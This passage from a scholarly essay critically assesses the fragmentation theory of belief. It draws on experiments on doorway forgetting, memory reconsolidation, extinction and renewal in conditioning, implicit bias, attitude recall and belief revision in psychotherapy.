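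Radvansky and colleagues explain the doorway results with the event horizon model. People form a mental model of each event, and going into a new room usually starts a new event. If someone carries an object from one room to another, it ends up in two event models. When the object's name appears, both models become active and compete, which causes errors even though they support the same answer. This resembles fragmentation in some ways, since there are separate structures, one active at a time, with the same information in more than one of them. But here the second copy makes the information harder to retrieve, whereas Bendaña and Mandelbaum think extra copies make a belief more available because more situations will activate one of them. Both could be true, since resisting revision is different from answering quickly, but the doorway experiments don't support the idea that more copies make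 a memory stronger.

The effect is less dependable than the early papers suggest. McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments for *Doorways do not always cause forgetting* and found no loss of memory for the objects themselves. In the first, 29 people wore virtual-reality headsets and recognised about 95% of the objects they were carrying, with or without a doorway. In the second, 45 people also had to count backwards. They recognised as many objects after a doorway as without one, but wrongly recognised more combinations that had never existed, such as a "green cross" after handling a green pole and a yellow cross (38% of the time, against 30% without a doorway). In the other two, people memorised the positions of 16 butterfly photographs and then walked along a corridor or watched a video of the walk. Curtains across the corridor changed their scores by less than half a percentage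 point, although most of them thought the curtains had made the task harder.

McFadyen and colleagues' virtual rooms all looked alike, and they suspect that more distinctive rooms might have brought the forgetting back. Lamont and Bilkey (2026), in *The effect of spatial boundaries on memory in a virtual environment*, built five rooms with different shapes, wall colours and animal pictures, and put two objects in each. They later asked people which object had come immediately before or after another. People who had explored without interruption scored 8.2 percentage points higher when the two objects had been in the same room, which only just reached significance (p = .050). Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that only distinctive rooms count as new environments. That would fit both results, but they need to make such decisions beforehand.

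Lamont and Bilkey also interrupted some participants by moving them to a separate virtual space for 25 seconds. When this happened in the middle of a room and the task was to remember a sequence of positions, the interrupted participants remembered the order of objects within the room less well than the uninterrupted ones. When the task was only to tap a block as soon as it lit up, there was no significant difference. The interrupted participants in both tasks had visited the same new environment, so a change of surroundings may not be enough to divide up what people remember. But the evidence for this is weak, because Lamont and Bilkey found no significant difference when they compared the two tasks directly.

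If a doorway closes one fragment and opens another, it should affect everything in the first fragment. Ongchoco and Xu (2024), in *Visual event boundaries trigger forgetting despite active maintenance in visual working memory*, showed 100 people an animated walk through a series of rooms. People saw five pictures one after another in a frame on the wall, and 12 seconds later had to pick them out at another frame. A doorway between the frames made them worse at recognizing the first picture but not the other four. Another 100 people saw three pictures, and again the doorway impaired memory only for the first. Since people saw all the pictures in the same place within a few seconds, they should have stored them in the same fragment. It is hard to see why closing that fragment would affect just one picture.

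Doorways also seem to weaken connections without breaking them. Nemeth, Frings and colleagues (2026), in *Knock, knock*, had 76 people press keys in response to letters and digits as they moved through a virtual building. When people make two responses in a row, they briefly link them, so repeating the first makes them quicker to repeat the second. This effect was 28 milliseconds when people made both responses in one room and 15 milliseconds when they passed through a doorway in between. In an earlier experiment, a more drastic change, from steering a monkey in a jungle to steering a fish under water, removed the link altogether. Key presses and memories of red cubes picked up a few seconds ago are very different from beliefs. But if boundaries between events vary in strength, a theory that uses them to explain how fragments open will need to account for that variation.

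### One list in another

The evidence for the Environmental Principle comes from experiments in which people confused two lists of objects. Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues (2007) introduced the design in *Reconsolidation of episodic memories*. People memorised a set of objects on the first day and a second set two days later. Half of them learned the second set in the original room, after describing what they had done there, and the other half learned it in a different room with no reminder. After another two days, they tried to recall the first set. Those who had received the reminder mistakenly included more objects from the second set than the others did. Other participants tried to recall the second set instead, and the reminder did not affect how many objects from the first set they included.

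Bendaña and Mandelbaum rely on a follow-up, *The dynamics of memory* by Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues (2008), which examined what kind of reminder is necessary. People learned 20 everyday objects, such as a tennis ball and a stapler, from a blue basket, and later learned another set laid out on a table. The reminder that led them to confuse the two lists was the room. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, learning the first list opens a fragment because the room is new. Returning to the room reactivates that fragment, so the second list is stored there too. People who learn the second list in a different room open a second fragment, which keeps the lists separate.

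This explains why people trying to recall the first list come up with objects from the second, but not why the reverse doesn't happen. If all 40 objects are in one fragment, a person trying to recall the second list should also come up with objects from the first. To avoid this prediction, Bendaña and Mandelbaum could suppose that people store the second list twice, once in the old fragment and once in a new one for the second day. But the room was the same on both days, so the Environmental Principle gives no reason to open a new fragment, unless two days are enough to make it a new environment.

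Hupbach and colleagues' own explanation is reconsolidation, the idea that recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so that new information can get into it before it settles again. *Human memory reconsolidation can be explained using the temporal context model* offers an alternative that needs neither unstable memories nor separate stores. In the temporal context model, a person's current mental context is a list of numbers, or vector, that changes gradually:

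cₜ = ρcₜ₋₁ + βcᴵᴺ

Here cₜ is the current context, cₜ₋₁ is the context a moment ago, and cᴵᴺ is the context that the latest experience brings to mind. β sets how much the latest experience contributes to the current context, and ρ sets how much of the earlier context remains. People link each item they learn to the context at the time, and later use a context to retrieve the items they linked to it.

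Let d₁ and d₂ be orthogonal unit vectors representing what was distinctive about the first and second days. People link the first list to d₁. A reminder on the second day brings back part of d₁, so they link the second list to a mixture, say 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. When asked for the first list, people think back to d₁. Objects from the first list match it with a strength of 1 and those from the second with a strength of 0.6, so people mistakenly include some objects from the second list. When asked for the second list, they think back to d₂. Objects from the second list match it with a strength of 0.8 and those from the first with a strength of 0, so people don't include any objects from the first list. This assumes that they think back to d₂ alone. If they brought back the whole mixture, objects from the first list would match it too.

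Several laboratories have found the same pattern of intrusions, but being in the same room isn't always enough to produce it. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, taught 64 people two lists of 25 words on consecutive days and tested them on both lists on the third day, always in the same room with the same experimenter. Before the second list, and again before the test, some people wrote about a sad event in their lives while others read about geography. Those who read about geography both times recalled an average of 3.9 words from the second list when asked for the first, and 2.4 words from the first when asked for the second. The other three groups showed no reliable imbalance. A second experiment also found the imbalance only when people's mood stayed the same throughout.

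Everyone in these experiments went back to the same room, so by the Environmental Principle they should all have added the second list to the first fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could treat mood as part of the environment, since they describe headings as ways of conceptualising a situation. Kiley and Parks think people need to be in the same state to retrieve the altered memory. Yet mood had no reliable effect on how many words people recalled correctly, which is a little surprising if matching moods help people to remember. Instructions matter as well. In *When Forgetting Preserves Memory*, people back in the original room could keep the second set out of the first if the experimenter told them to forget the first set, particularly just before they learned the second.

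In the 2007 experiments, the intrusions appeared only if some time passed between learning the second list and the test. Kiley (2022), in *The time window of reconsolidation*, describes this as a challenge to explanations based on context, because people should have linked the second list to the old context immediately. It is equally a challenge to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, in which the new objects enter the old fragment as soon as people learn them. If the delay really is necessary, reconsolidation has an advantage over both explanations.

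If Bendaña and Mandelbaum do allow people to store the second list twice, though, their explanation would be very close to the temporal context model. In both, the second list is connected to each day and the first list to only one. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum would have two copies of "stapler" in two fragments, while the temporal context model has one "stapler" linked to two contexts. Counting mistakes in recall can't distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter would have to change what people believe about the stapler on one of the days, and then see whether they had also changed their minds about it on the other.

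## How are fragments revised, merged and kept apart?

If people store a belief about the stapler in two fragments, they can revise it in one and keep the old belief in the other. Bendaña and Mandelbaum therefore need an account of revision, and theirs treats a contradiction within one fragment differently from a contradiction between two.

### A contradiction inside one fragment

Suppose you have always believed that Bert owns Bar Bert. One evening the barman tells you that the owner is Susan and that no Bert has ever worked there. Your Bar Bert fragment now contains both the belief that Bert owns the café and its negation. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect your mind to notice the contradiction without effort, causing dissonance, an unpleasant feeling that psychologists have studied mainly by getting people to act against their opinions.

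Some ways of dealing with dissonance relieve it only temporarily, such as thinking about something else that matters to you, concentrating on the feeling instead of its cause, or getting drunk. The contradiction stays in the fragment, so the discomfort comes back. In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that if you keep your attention elsewhere for long enough, the whole fragment may become inactive, which could put off the discomfort for days or weeks while the contradiction remains.

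A more lasting solution is to change one of the beliefs. You could erase the one you have less evidence for or, more likely, the one you identify with less. You could also sequester it, which means moving it to another fragment and cutting its inferential links. For example, the belief that Bert owns the café would no longer be connected to your belief that he named it after himself, so fewer trains of thought would lead to it.

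Bendaña and Mandelbaum doubt that people ever erase a belief because they have lost their evidence for it or think they shouldn't hold it. Both accept that a blow to the head could erase one. If they are right, someone who changes their mind normally sequesters the old belief, and a person's stock of beliefs hardly ever shrinks.

It would then matter a good deal where sequestered beliefs go, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't specify this. If the belief about Bert ends up in your office fragment, you might one day tell a colleague about Bert, the owner of your favourite café. Cutting the links is supposed to make this less likely. But if opening a fragment activates everything in it, as the "pusillanimous" example suggests, the belief will become active whenever its new fragment opens, even without links.

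### A contradiction across two fragments

Suppose your office and pool fragments disagree about Maria's number. You feel no discomfort in either place and have no reason to revise anything. Then Maria walks into the office with wet hair and a swimming bag. This reminds you of the pool, so both fragments become active.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum call the next step Merge. If two active fragments contain inconsistent information, the mind deletes, deactivates or sequesters the weaker belief, then combines what is left into one new fragment. You would then have a single fragment about the payroll, the printer, the coin for the lockers and Maria's Tuesday swim, with only one belief about her number.

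This is a drastic way to correct a phone number. Merge also applies when you aren't thinking about the beliefs that conflict. Two large fragments will probably disagree about something, so a passing thought about the pool could merge the pool fragment with the office fragment because of an old bus timetable. Two active fragments that agree about everything would stay separate, since Merge applies only to inconsistent ones. After enough mergers, someone who often thinks about one place while in another might have just a few enormous fragments, which would be much closer to the Web. To avoid this, people must open new fragments about as fast as they merge old ones, or seldom have two conflicting fragments active together.

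In another footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow that two fragments might synchronise without merging. The fragments keep their contents and remain separate, so they can diverge again later. This is unclear, because if the contents stay exactly the same, the contradiction remains. Perhaps the mind corrects the conflicting belief in both fragments and leaves everything else alone. You would then have the same number for Maria at the office and at the pool, but your beliefs about the printer would stay in the office fragment. This seems a more plausible account than merging of how people clear up a small misunderstanding, though this reading rests on a single sentence.

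### Five copies of one mistake

Locality and Redundancy together make false beliefs hard to correct. Suppose a man believes that goldfish forget everything within a few seconds, and he stores copies of this belief in five fragments, one each for his office, his gym, his local pub, his sister's flat and his old school. A biologist corrects him at the pub. By Locality, he revises only the pub fragment. If a later question about goldfish is equally likely to activate any of the five fragments, there is a four in five chance that it will activate one that still contains the old belief.

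Further corrections help if they come in different settings. If each setting is equally likely every time, the chance that a question will meet the old belief after k corrections is

(4/5)ᵏ,

or 64% after two corrections, 33% after five and 11% after ten. On average, it takes 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 11.4 corrections to reach all five copies. If the biologist corrects him only at the pub, however, the chance stays at 80% for ever. He would also be quite sincere in telling the biologist that he no longer believes it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reason in much the same way about prejudice, where breaking one copy of a stereotyped association leaves the others intact.

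A merger changes these odds. Suppose that, after one correction, something at the office reminds the man of the pub. Both fragments become active, their beliefs about goldfish conflict, and the fragments merge. The outcome depends on which belief is weaker and how often the new fragment becomes active.

| After one correction at the pub | Fragments with the old belief | Chance that a question meets it |
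|---|---|---|
| No merger | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Merger, correction survives, new fragment opens in both settings | 3 of 4 | 60% |
| Merger, correction survives, new fragment opens no more often than the others | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Merger, old belief survives | 4 of 4 | 100% |

The difference between 60% and 75% depends on whether the merged fragment keeps both headings, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum leave open. Synchronising would give 60% if the correction survived, because there would still be five fragments and two of them would contain it. In the last row, the man loses all the benefit of the correction just because he thought about the pub while at work. Reminding people of a correction in a new setting could therefore backfire if the evidence for it seemed weak.

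### Acting on contradictory beliefs

Bendaña and Mandelbaum ask how someone who believed that their bathtub both was and wasn't full of snakes would manage to wash. They answer that the two beliefs would rarely be active at once. They borrow a principle that the computer scientist Drew McDermott described in 1987, "let sleeping dogs lie", according to which a mind saves energy unless an outside event or command makes it do more. Under this principle, a fragment stays inactive unless a search targets its heading, and the search stops once it finds that heading.

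Suppose a woman learns at the office that her report is due on Friday. At home, her husband passes on a message that it isn't. When she plans her work at the office, the search stops at the office fragment, and she promises a colleague that she will finish by Friday. When she plans the weekend at home, it stops at the home fragment, and she agrees to leave for the coast on Thursday. Neither decision is confused, but she can't do both. The sleeping-dogs principle explains how a person with contradictory beliefs can decide what to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the decisions will be compatible.

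The same principle could make specialised knowledge a disadvantage. Suppose someone wonders when warblers pass through New York. If they have a warbler fragment that lacks the answer, they should stop searching when they find that fragment. If they had no warbler fragment, they would go on to look under "tree" or "New York" and might find the answer there. Bendaña and Mandelbaum may not intend the rule to be so strict, but a looser one would let more conflicting fragments become active together.

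### Forgetting what one used to think

Bendaña and Mandelbaum offer what they call "suggestive evidence" for Merge. After people change their attitude to something, they have trouble recalling their earlier attitude, even if they stated it recently, and tend to guess that it was the same as their present one. This is roughly what we should expect if Merge had removed the old attitude or made it inaccessible.

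Daryl Bem and H. K. McConnell published the classic experiment in 1970. Woodyard, in *Self-perception, dissonance, and premanipulation attitudes*, explains that people wrote an essay against their own position, which usually shifts their opinion towards the essay. Some then stated their current attitude, while others tried to recall the attitude they had before writing. The second group misremembered, giving answers close to the first group's current attitudes. Bem proposed that people work out their attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would, so their earlier attitude has little effect on the attitude they report.

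Woodyard tested whether the earlier attitude makes no difference. Students at the University of Windsor rated their support for free university education on a nine-point scale, with low numbers meaning strong support. A week later, 20 strong supporters and 20 fairly neutral students wrote essays against abolishing fees. The supporters' average rating rose from 1.25 to 2.95, so they still clearly supported free education, though less strongly. The neutral students' average barely changed, from 5.25 to 4.95. The supporters' new rating looks like a compromise between their old attitude and the essay, whereas Merge, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe it, removes one of two contradictory beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that each rating reflects many beliefs about fees, and that the students lost only some of them.

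Woodyard also mentions a modified version of Bem and McConnell's experiment in which people with extreme attitudes on a matter they thought important recalled those attitudes accurately. Such people may be able to keep a record of their former opinion, or the essay may not have changed their minds much.

Later work has found the same bias without essays. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), students with firm views on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children read a text about the research several weeks after first giving their opinion. The table gives average ratings for students who read a text arguing against their view, scored so that 1 is the firmest version of their original opinion and 5 is "unsure".

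| Experiment | Original belief | Belief after reading | Recalled original belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 students in all) | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| 2 (117 students in all) | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

In both experiments, the recalled belief was about three-quarters of the way from the original belief to the new one. The students' memories were poor, but on average they didn't just report their current opinion.

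The same thing happens outside the laboratory. In *From Primary to Presidency*, Grady, Ditto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 602 American adults in May 2016, then surveyed those who stayed in the study just before the presidential election and again in January. People who had changed their opinion of a candidate remembered their earlier opinion as closer to their current one than it had been, and most were unaware of the bias.

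None of this requires Merge. As Wolfe and Williams explain, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct their old attitudes. They start from what they think now, ask themselves whether they are likely to have changed, and usually assume that they haven't. Grady and colleagues point out that people who expect to have changed, for instance because they have just finished a self-improvement programme, are more willing to remember their past selves as different. Ross's proposal explains this, whereas Merge makes no prediction about it. The two explanations are compatible, since people whose old attitude had been deleted would have to reconstruct it somehow, but Ross's works equally well if the old attitude is still in memory, unused.

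The bias also affects memories that involve no contradictory beliefs. Grady and colleagues describe a study of people who had supported Ross Perot in the 1992 presidential election. Some turned against him when he dropped out of the race but voted for him after he came back, and they later remembered being less angry about his withdrawal than they had said at the time. Being angry in July and content in November is not a contradiction, so Merge had nothing to remove.

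A more basic problem is that these experiments test what people remember about their former beliefs. "I used to think that spanking works" doesn't contradict "spanking doesn't work", so one fragment can contain both. Most adults who once believed in Father Christmas remember doing so. Merge could delete a belief and leave the memory of having held it, or the memory could fade while the belief survives in another fragment. A better test would be to change people's opinion in one place, and later ask for their current opinion both there and where they gave their original one. If the relevant fragments have merged, the answers should agree.

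### Conflicts that people notice and keep

Aronowitz gives an example that is harder to reconcile with Merge. In Book 7 of the *Confessions*, Augustine says he came to accept that God is not physical but could not stop picturing God as spread out through space. He tried to drive the images out, but they returned almost immediately. The conflict continued even though he was at least somewhat aware of it. According to Merge, two active fragments that disagree about whether God occupies space should have become one consistent fragment.

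Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that the fragments were never active at the same time. They suggest that a fragment might become active or inactive within a second or less, citing evidence that people can switch between trusting and distrusting mindsets from one trial of an experiment to the next. Augustine's images scattered and came back "in the flash of an eye", which sounds like rapid switching. But if we can describe any lasting, noticed conflict as rapid switching, no such conflict could count against Merge. We would need independent evidence that one fragment had become inactive before the other became active.

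Aronowitz suggests instead that the conflict lasted because one side was abstract and the other visual. This fits Bendaña and Mandelbaum's idea that consistency is mainly a matter of form. A mental picture of something vast doesn't have the form of "God is not physical" with the "not" removed, so automatic detection might miss the conflict, though Augustine could still work it out for himself. If this is right, Merge applies only to conflicts between beliefs in a suitable format, which may exclude many of the conflicts that trouble people.

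Augustine's problem seems to be common. Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Embodied God*, found that Christians' intuitions about the physical nature of persons coexist with, and interfere with, what they have learned about God, the Holy Spirit and Jesus. The Psychonomic Society's *God is human-like* describes earlier experiments in which people took longer to judge statements about God when theology and human-like intuition implied different answers. Even people who taught religion and people who had been Christians for more than 80 years showed this delay. If the delay occurs because both answers become active, decades of coactivation have not made them consistent. It would be strange for Bendaña and Mandelbaum to deny that the intuition is a belief, because they require very little of a belief.

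Their claim about discomfort has better support than Merge. In *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency*, Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna asked people about capital punishment and abortion, and measured how quickly their favourable and unfavourable evaluations came to mind. Among people whose evaluations conflicted to the same degree, those who could bring both to mind quickly felt the conflict most, as we should expect if a conflict bothers people only when both sides are active. Yet these people still had both evaluations, although they should have had the most opportunities for Merge to remove one. Their evaluations may not have been contradictory, though, since someone can consistently think that capital punishment deters murder and that it kills innocent people.

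### Delusions

In *How the Cognitive Science of Belief Can Transform the Study of Mental Health*, Mandelbaum and Porot use sequestering to explain why people with delusions often don't act on them. In Cotard's syndrome, a person may believe that they are dead and still sit down to dinner. Mandelbaum and Porot suggest that the belief "I am dead" is in one fragment and the knowledge that the dead don't get hungry is in another, so the person feels hungry and eats without connecting the two.

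Philosophers often object to treating delusions as beliefs because people with delusions don't behave as real believers would. In *Can fragmentationism help a doxastic account of delusions?*, Rivadulla (2020) argues that an earlier account based on fragmentation, by Martin Davies and Andy Egan, can explain either why a delusion lasts or why the person acts inconsistently, but not both. Davies and Egan assume that people update their beliefs according to the rules of probability. Rivadulla thinks Bendaña and Mandelbaum's model does better because it lets people's motives concerning themselves affect what they believe.

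Separate storage explains the dinner, but it doesn't show sequestering, which in Bendaña and Mandelbaum's sense requires the mind to have moved a belief because it conflicted with another. The person presumably learned that the dead don't eat long before becoming ill, and the two beliefs may never have been in the same fragment.

Mandelbaum and Porot don't think that bringing the beliefs together would necessarily cure the delusion. To give it up, someone who has told everyone that they are dead, and been called irrational for it, would have to admit that they had been irrational, which threatens a belief about themselves they badly want to keep. It is easier to give up the belief that dead people's stomachs never growl.

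## Why does old information return when the context changes?

If people revise only the fragment that is active at the time, an old belief should return when a change of context activates an uncorrected copy. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see this pattern in experiments on conditioning and prejudice, and a related one in people who guess the answer to the same question twice.

### A bell in two rooms

Their first example is an effect called ABA renewal, after the order in which an animal visits two rooms:

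1. In room A, an experimenter repeatedly rings a bell and then gives a dog food, until the dog salivates at the bell alone.
2. In room B, the experimenter rings the bell without giving any food. The dog salivates less and less, and eventually not at all. This stage is called extinction.
3. The experimenter takes the dog back to room A and rings the bell. The dog salivates again, although nobody has paired the bell with food since step 1.

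The response can also return if the experimenter waits a while after extinction, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that researchers have found renewal in almost every kind of conditioning they have checked, even after as many as 160 extinction trials. Renewal occurs in people, rodents and pigeons, according to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*. The same paper gives the example of someone who overcomes a fear of spiders through exposure therapy, which relies on extinction. With renewal, the fear may return outside the place where the therapy happened.

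These results rule out the simplest theory of extinction, on which the animal unlearns the connection. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard model of conditioning, the strength V of the connection between bell and food changes on each trial by

ΔV = α(λ − V),

where α is the speed of learning and λ is 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't. If V starts at 1 and α is 0.2, then 20 trials without food reduce it to 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. After 160 trials there is practically nothing left to return. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes this as the model's main weakness, and says that researchers widely accept that extinction is not unlearning.

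Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain renewal with two fragments. The dog stores the connection between bell and food in a fragment for room A. During extinction in room B, that fragment is inactive, and the dog stores what it learns in the other fragment. The room A fragment therefore stays unchanged, and going back to room A reactivates it. They allow either name, association or belief, for what the dog has stored.

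Step 2 raises a problem, however, because the dog salivates when it first hears the bell in room B and must therefore already be using what it learned in room A. If the fragment for room A is active at that point, the missing food should lead the dog to revise it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that the bell briefly opens the old fragment, and the dog copies the connection between bell and food into a new fragment for room B before the old one closes. But the old fragment would have to close before the dog noticed the missing food. Otherwise the two fragments would conflict while both were active, and Merge would apply.

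Spontaneous recovery is harder to explain in this way. Bendaña and Mandelbaum attribute it to a change in "temporal context", treating a later time like a different place. But a dog that returns to room A is back where it learned about the food, while three weeks after extinction it is at a third time, even further from the original learning than extinction was. If the new time opens a new fragment, that fragment should be empty. If the dog falls back on a recent fragment, it should be the one from extinction. Bendaña and Mandelbaum need to explain why the oldest fragment opens instead.

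### Two meanings for one bell

The psychologist Mark Bouton explains renewal without mentioning fragments. In *Context, ambiguity, and unlearning*, he argues that extinction gives the bell a second meaning and leaves the first intact. The bell is then like an ambiguous word, which people interpret according to their surroundings. They react differently to "Fire!" in a cinema and in a shooting gallery. The bell likewise means food in room A and no food in room B.

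Bouton's explanation is very close to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's. On both accounts, the animal keeps what it first learned, learns something else that conflicts with it, and uses one or the other depending on the context. Bouton doesn't need duplicates, since the animal has one connection between the bell and food and another between the bell and no food. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't need them here either, unless the dog makes the copy described above. They present renewal as evidence for Redundancy, but an animal could show renewal without storing anything twice, since two fragments with opposite contents are an example of Inconsistency.

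The accounts differ over how closely each lesson is tied to its context. Bouton, in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes extinction as inhibition specific to the context in which the animal learned it. If the first lesson is less specific to its context, that explains why the dog salivates at the start of step 2, and the response could return anywhere other than room B. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, both lessons are tied to the places where the dog learned them, so the response should return mainly in room A.

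An experiment with male rats suggests that returning to the place of original learning revives an extinguished response more reliably than just leaving the place of extinction. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* reports clear renewal when rats returned to the place where they had first learned to expect alcohol or sugar (ABA). When they went to a third place instead (ABC), only some showed renewal, and the result approached statistical significance only with a larger sample. Rats that learned and extinguished the response in one place and then moved to another (AAB) showed no renewal. Bendaña and Mandelbaum should expect the AAB result, because the rats would have had a single fragment for the first place and would have revised it during extinction. This is only one experiment, though, and spontaneous recovery is a problem for the same reasoning.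 If extinction in the original place revises the only relevant fragment, waiting shouldn't bring the response back.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum say it is unclear how the Web could accommodate renewal. It could do so if the dog learned about the rooms as well as the bell. "The bell means food in room A" and "the bell doesn't mean food in room B" are consistent, so a single store could contain both, and the dog would be right to believe them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum come close to this view when they say that, given Fragmentation, an association relates the bell, the food and a context. If the dog has learned the context as part of the association, there is no need for a separate store labeled with that context.

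The Rescorla-Wagner model can do something similar if it treats the room as another signal. Suppose the bell has a strength of 1 when extinction begins and room B has a strength of 0. The dog expects food and gets none, and the model divides the correction equally between the two signals. The bell falls to 0.5 and room B falls to −0.5, so together they predict no food. If the dog then hears the bell in room A, the −0.5 is missing and half the original response returns. (This ignores anything the dog learned about room A itself.)

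*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* explains spontaneous recovery by adding that the room's inhibiting effect decays over time. If room B goes from −0.5 to −0.1 in a month, the bell will produce a response of 0.4 there. The paper also predicts that waiting will increase the response less if the test takes place outside the extinction room. As far as its authors knew, this prediction was untested. The model has one number for each signal and no separate stores. It also explains why waiting brings back the old response, whereas appealing to a change of "temporal context" doesn't.

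### Prejudice that comes back

Bendaña and Mandelbaum apply the same idea to implicit bias, meaning preferences or stereotypes that psychologists measure without asking people about them. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort faces and words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one part of the race version, White faces share a key with good words and Black faces share the other key with bad words. Another part reverses these pairings. Psychologists interpret faster sorting with the first arrangement as an implicit preference for White people.

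In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested whether reductions in this preference last. They chose nine interventions (including one intended as a sham) that had immediately lowered IAT scores in earlier research. In one, people read a story in which a White man assaults them and locks them in the boot of his car, and a young Black man rescues them. This had been the most effective of 17 interventions tested earlier, reducing scores by about half a standard deviation. In another, people practised pairing admired Black people such as Oprah Winfrey with good words and notorious White people such as Adolf Hitler with bad ones.

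Across two studies with 6,321 participants, all nine interventions reduced implicit preferences on an immediate test. None had an effect when people took the test again several hours to several days later. Of 585 earlier experiments on changing implicit associations, only 22 had checked whether the change lasted beyond a single session, and nine of those found clear evidence that it did.

On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, each intervention changed only some copies of the stereotype, and the later test activated others because the context was different. But it isn't obvious that the context was different. In the first study, people took part online both times, some may have used the same laptop at the same desk, and the test was nearly the same. If fragments have headings that match a person's situation, taking the IAT again should have been a good way to reactivate the fragment from the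 first session. Bendaña and Mandelbaum therefore have to rely on the passage of time to change the context, as they do with spontaneous recovery.

A simpler explanation is that the interventions never changed anything people had stored. The experimenters told participants who read the story to keep it in mind during the test. Participants could do that a minute later, but had no reason to be thinking about the story three days later. Lai and colleagues warn that a change in IAT scores doesn't guarantee a change in associations, because other things influence the scores too.

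Many researchers also consider the IAT a noisy test because people's scores vary so much from one occasion to the next (Elder, Wilson and Calanchini, 2024). That criticism applies only if the test is supposed to measure a lasting trait. According to a rival theory, the Bias of Crowds, differences between situations explain people's responses better than differences between people do.

Noise alone wouldn't produce Lai and colleagues' result. Random errors make individual scores unreliable, but they largely cancel out in an average over thousands of people, so a lasting reduction in bias should still have shown up. The situation people are in is a more promising explanation. Vuletich and Payne (2019), in *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, reanalysed data from 4,842 participants in Lai and colleagues' second study and found that the average for each university campus returned to its earlier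 level of bias, but individuals did not return to theirs. The correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.72 for campuses and 0.25 for individuals.

If the reanalysis is right, Bendaña and Mandelbaum need to restate the observation they want to explain. They describe a person whose bias goes down and then recovers because most of that person's copies of the stereotype are intact. In the reanalysis, the campus average recovered, while individual scores moved around it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that students on the same campus encounter the same surroundings, which open similar fragments, and they cite the Bias of Crowds with approval. But the surroundings could equally well make some associations in a single store easier to bring to mind than others, which doesn't require anyone to have several copies of the same stereotype.

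Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 2012 paper by Patricia Devine and colleagues as an example of implicit bias recovering after a brief delay, but the reduction in that paper's trial lasted. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* reports that 91 students either received training to break the "habit" of prejudice or served as controls. The trained students' IAT scores fell and were still lower eight weeks later, which was unprecedented at the time. Fragmentation can allow for this if the students kept practising in many settings and so revised many fragments. A theory with a single store of beliefs could also explain it, since people who keep practising a new response get better at it.

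### Changing a belief in therapy

If corrections are local, a therapist who persuades a client in the consulting room may have changed very little. Grodniewicz (2024), in *Belief revision in psychotherapy*, develops this into an argument about cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). A central technique of classical CBT is cognitive restructuring, in which the therapist helps clients find evidence against the beliefs that make them suffer. Clients are then supposed to revise those beliefs, which should also change the feelings and behaviour that depend on them.

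Grodniewicz argues that restructuring beliefs in therapy relies on "unificationism", the view that all of a person's beliefs form one consistent set and are equally accessible at all times. Evidence discussed on a Tuesday afternoon would correct the beliefs that guide the client on Saturday night only if this view were true. If beliefs are stored in separate fragments, restructuring changes only the ones active during therapy.

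Grodniewicz's example is John, who grew up with violent, alcoholic parents and believes he must always be on his guard or other people will hurt him. In therapy, John considers how reliable and loving his partner Jill is, and says with full conviction that he doesn't have to be on his guard with her. Then they have a minor quarrel, and he finds himself thinking she is just like the others. Grodniewicz thinks John has changed his mind in the fragment he uses for calm reflection but still has the old belief in others. A defender of unificationism would probably say John hasn't really changed his mind. A therapist who accepts Grodniewicz's view can take what John says in the session at face value.

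Therapists often ask clients to examine their thoughts at home, and clients who do more of this homework tend to do better. Grodniewicz thinks this fits Fragmentation, because clients who do homework revise their beliefs in new contexts. The evidence is weak, since these clients may also be more motivated or less ill. Homework also can't cover every context. A person can question a belief on the train to a stressful meeting, but can hardly do so during a serious argument or a difficult exam. If they stop arguing to reflect, they have left the context in which the belief causes harm.

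Grodniewicz claims only that CBT may work by some means other than changing beliefs. Some therapists already think that cognitive restructuring leaves the harmful belief unchanged and makes a more helpful one easier to bring to mind, so that the two compete. This could happen whether the mind has one store of beliefs or several.

The therapist also doesn't have to assume as much as the argument requires. For restructuring to help John, his new belief has to be available when he quarrels with Jill, but it doesn't have to be consistent with everything else he believes or available at every moment. Unificationism would guarantee that the change carries over, but something much weaker might too, such as a reminder that works during quarrels.

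Grodniewicz prefers newer therapies that teach clients to act well despite their unwelcome thoughts, and credits behavioural methods, including exposure, with much of what helps people. But exposure depends on extinction, the clearest case of learning that fails to carry over from one place to another. Grodniewicz acknowledges in a footnote that skills and habits may be fragmented too. If they are, the newer therapies have the same problem as the old one.

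### Two guesses from one person

Francis Galton found in 1906 that the average of about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox was only a pound out. Such averages are often accurate because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found a smaller version of the effect within individuals. They asked people eight questions such as "What percent of the world's airports are in the United States?" and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. One group guessed again immediately and another after three weeks. On average, the second guesses were worse than the first, but the average of the two was better than either.

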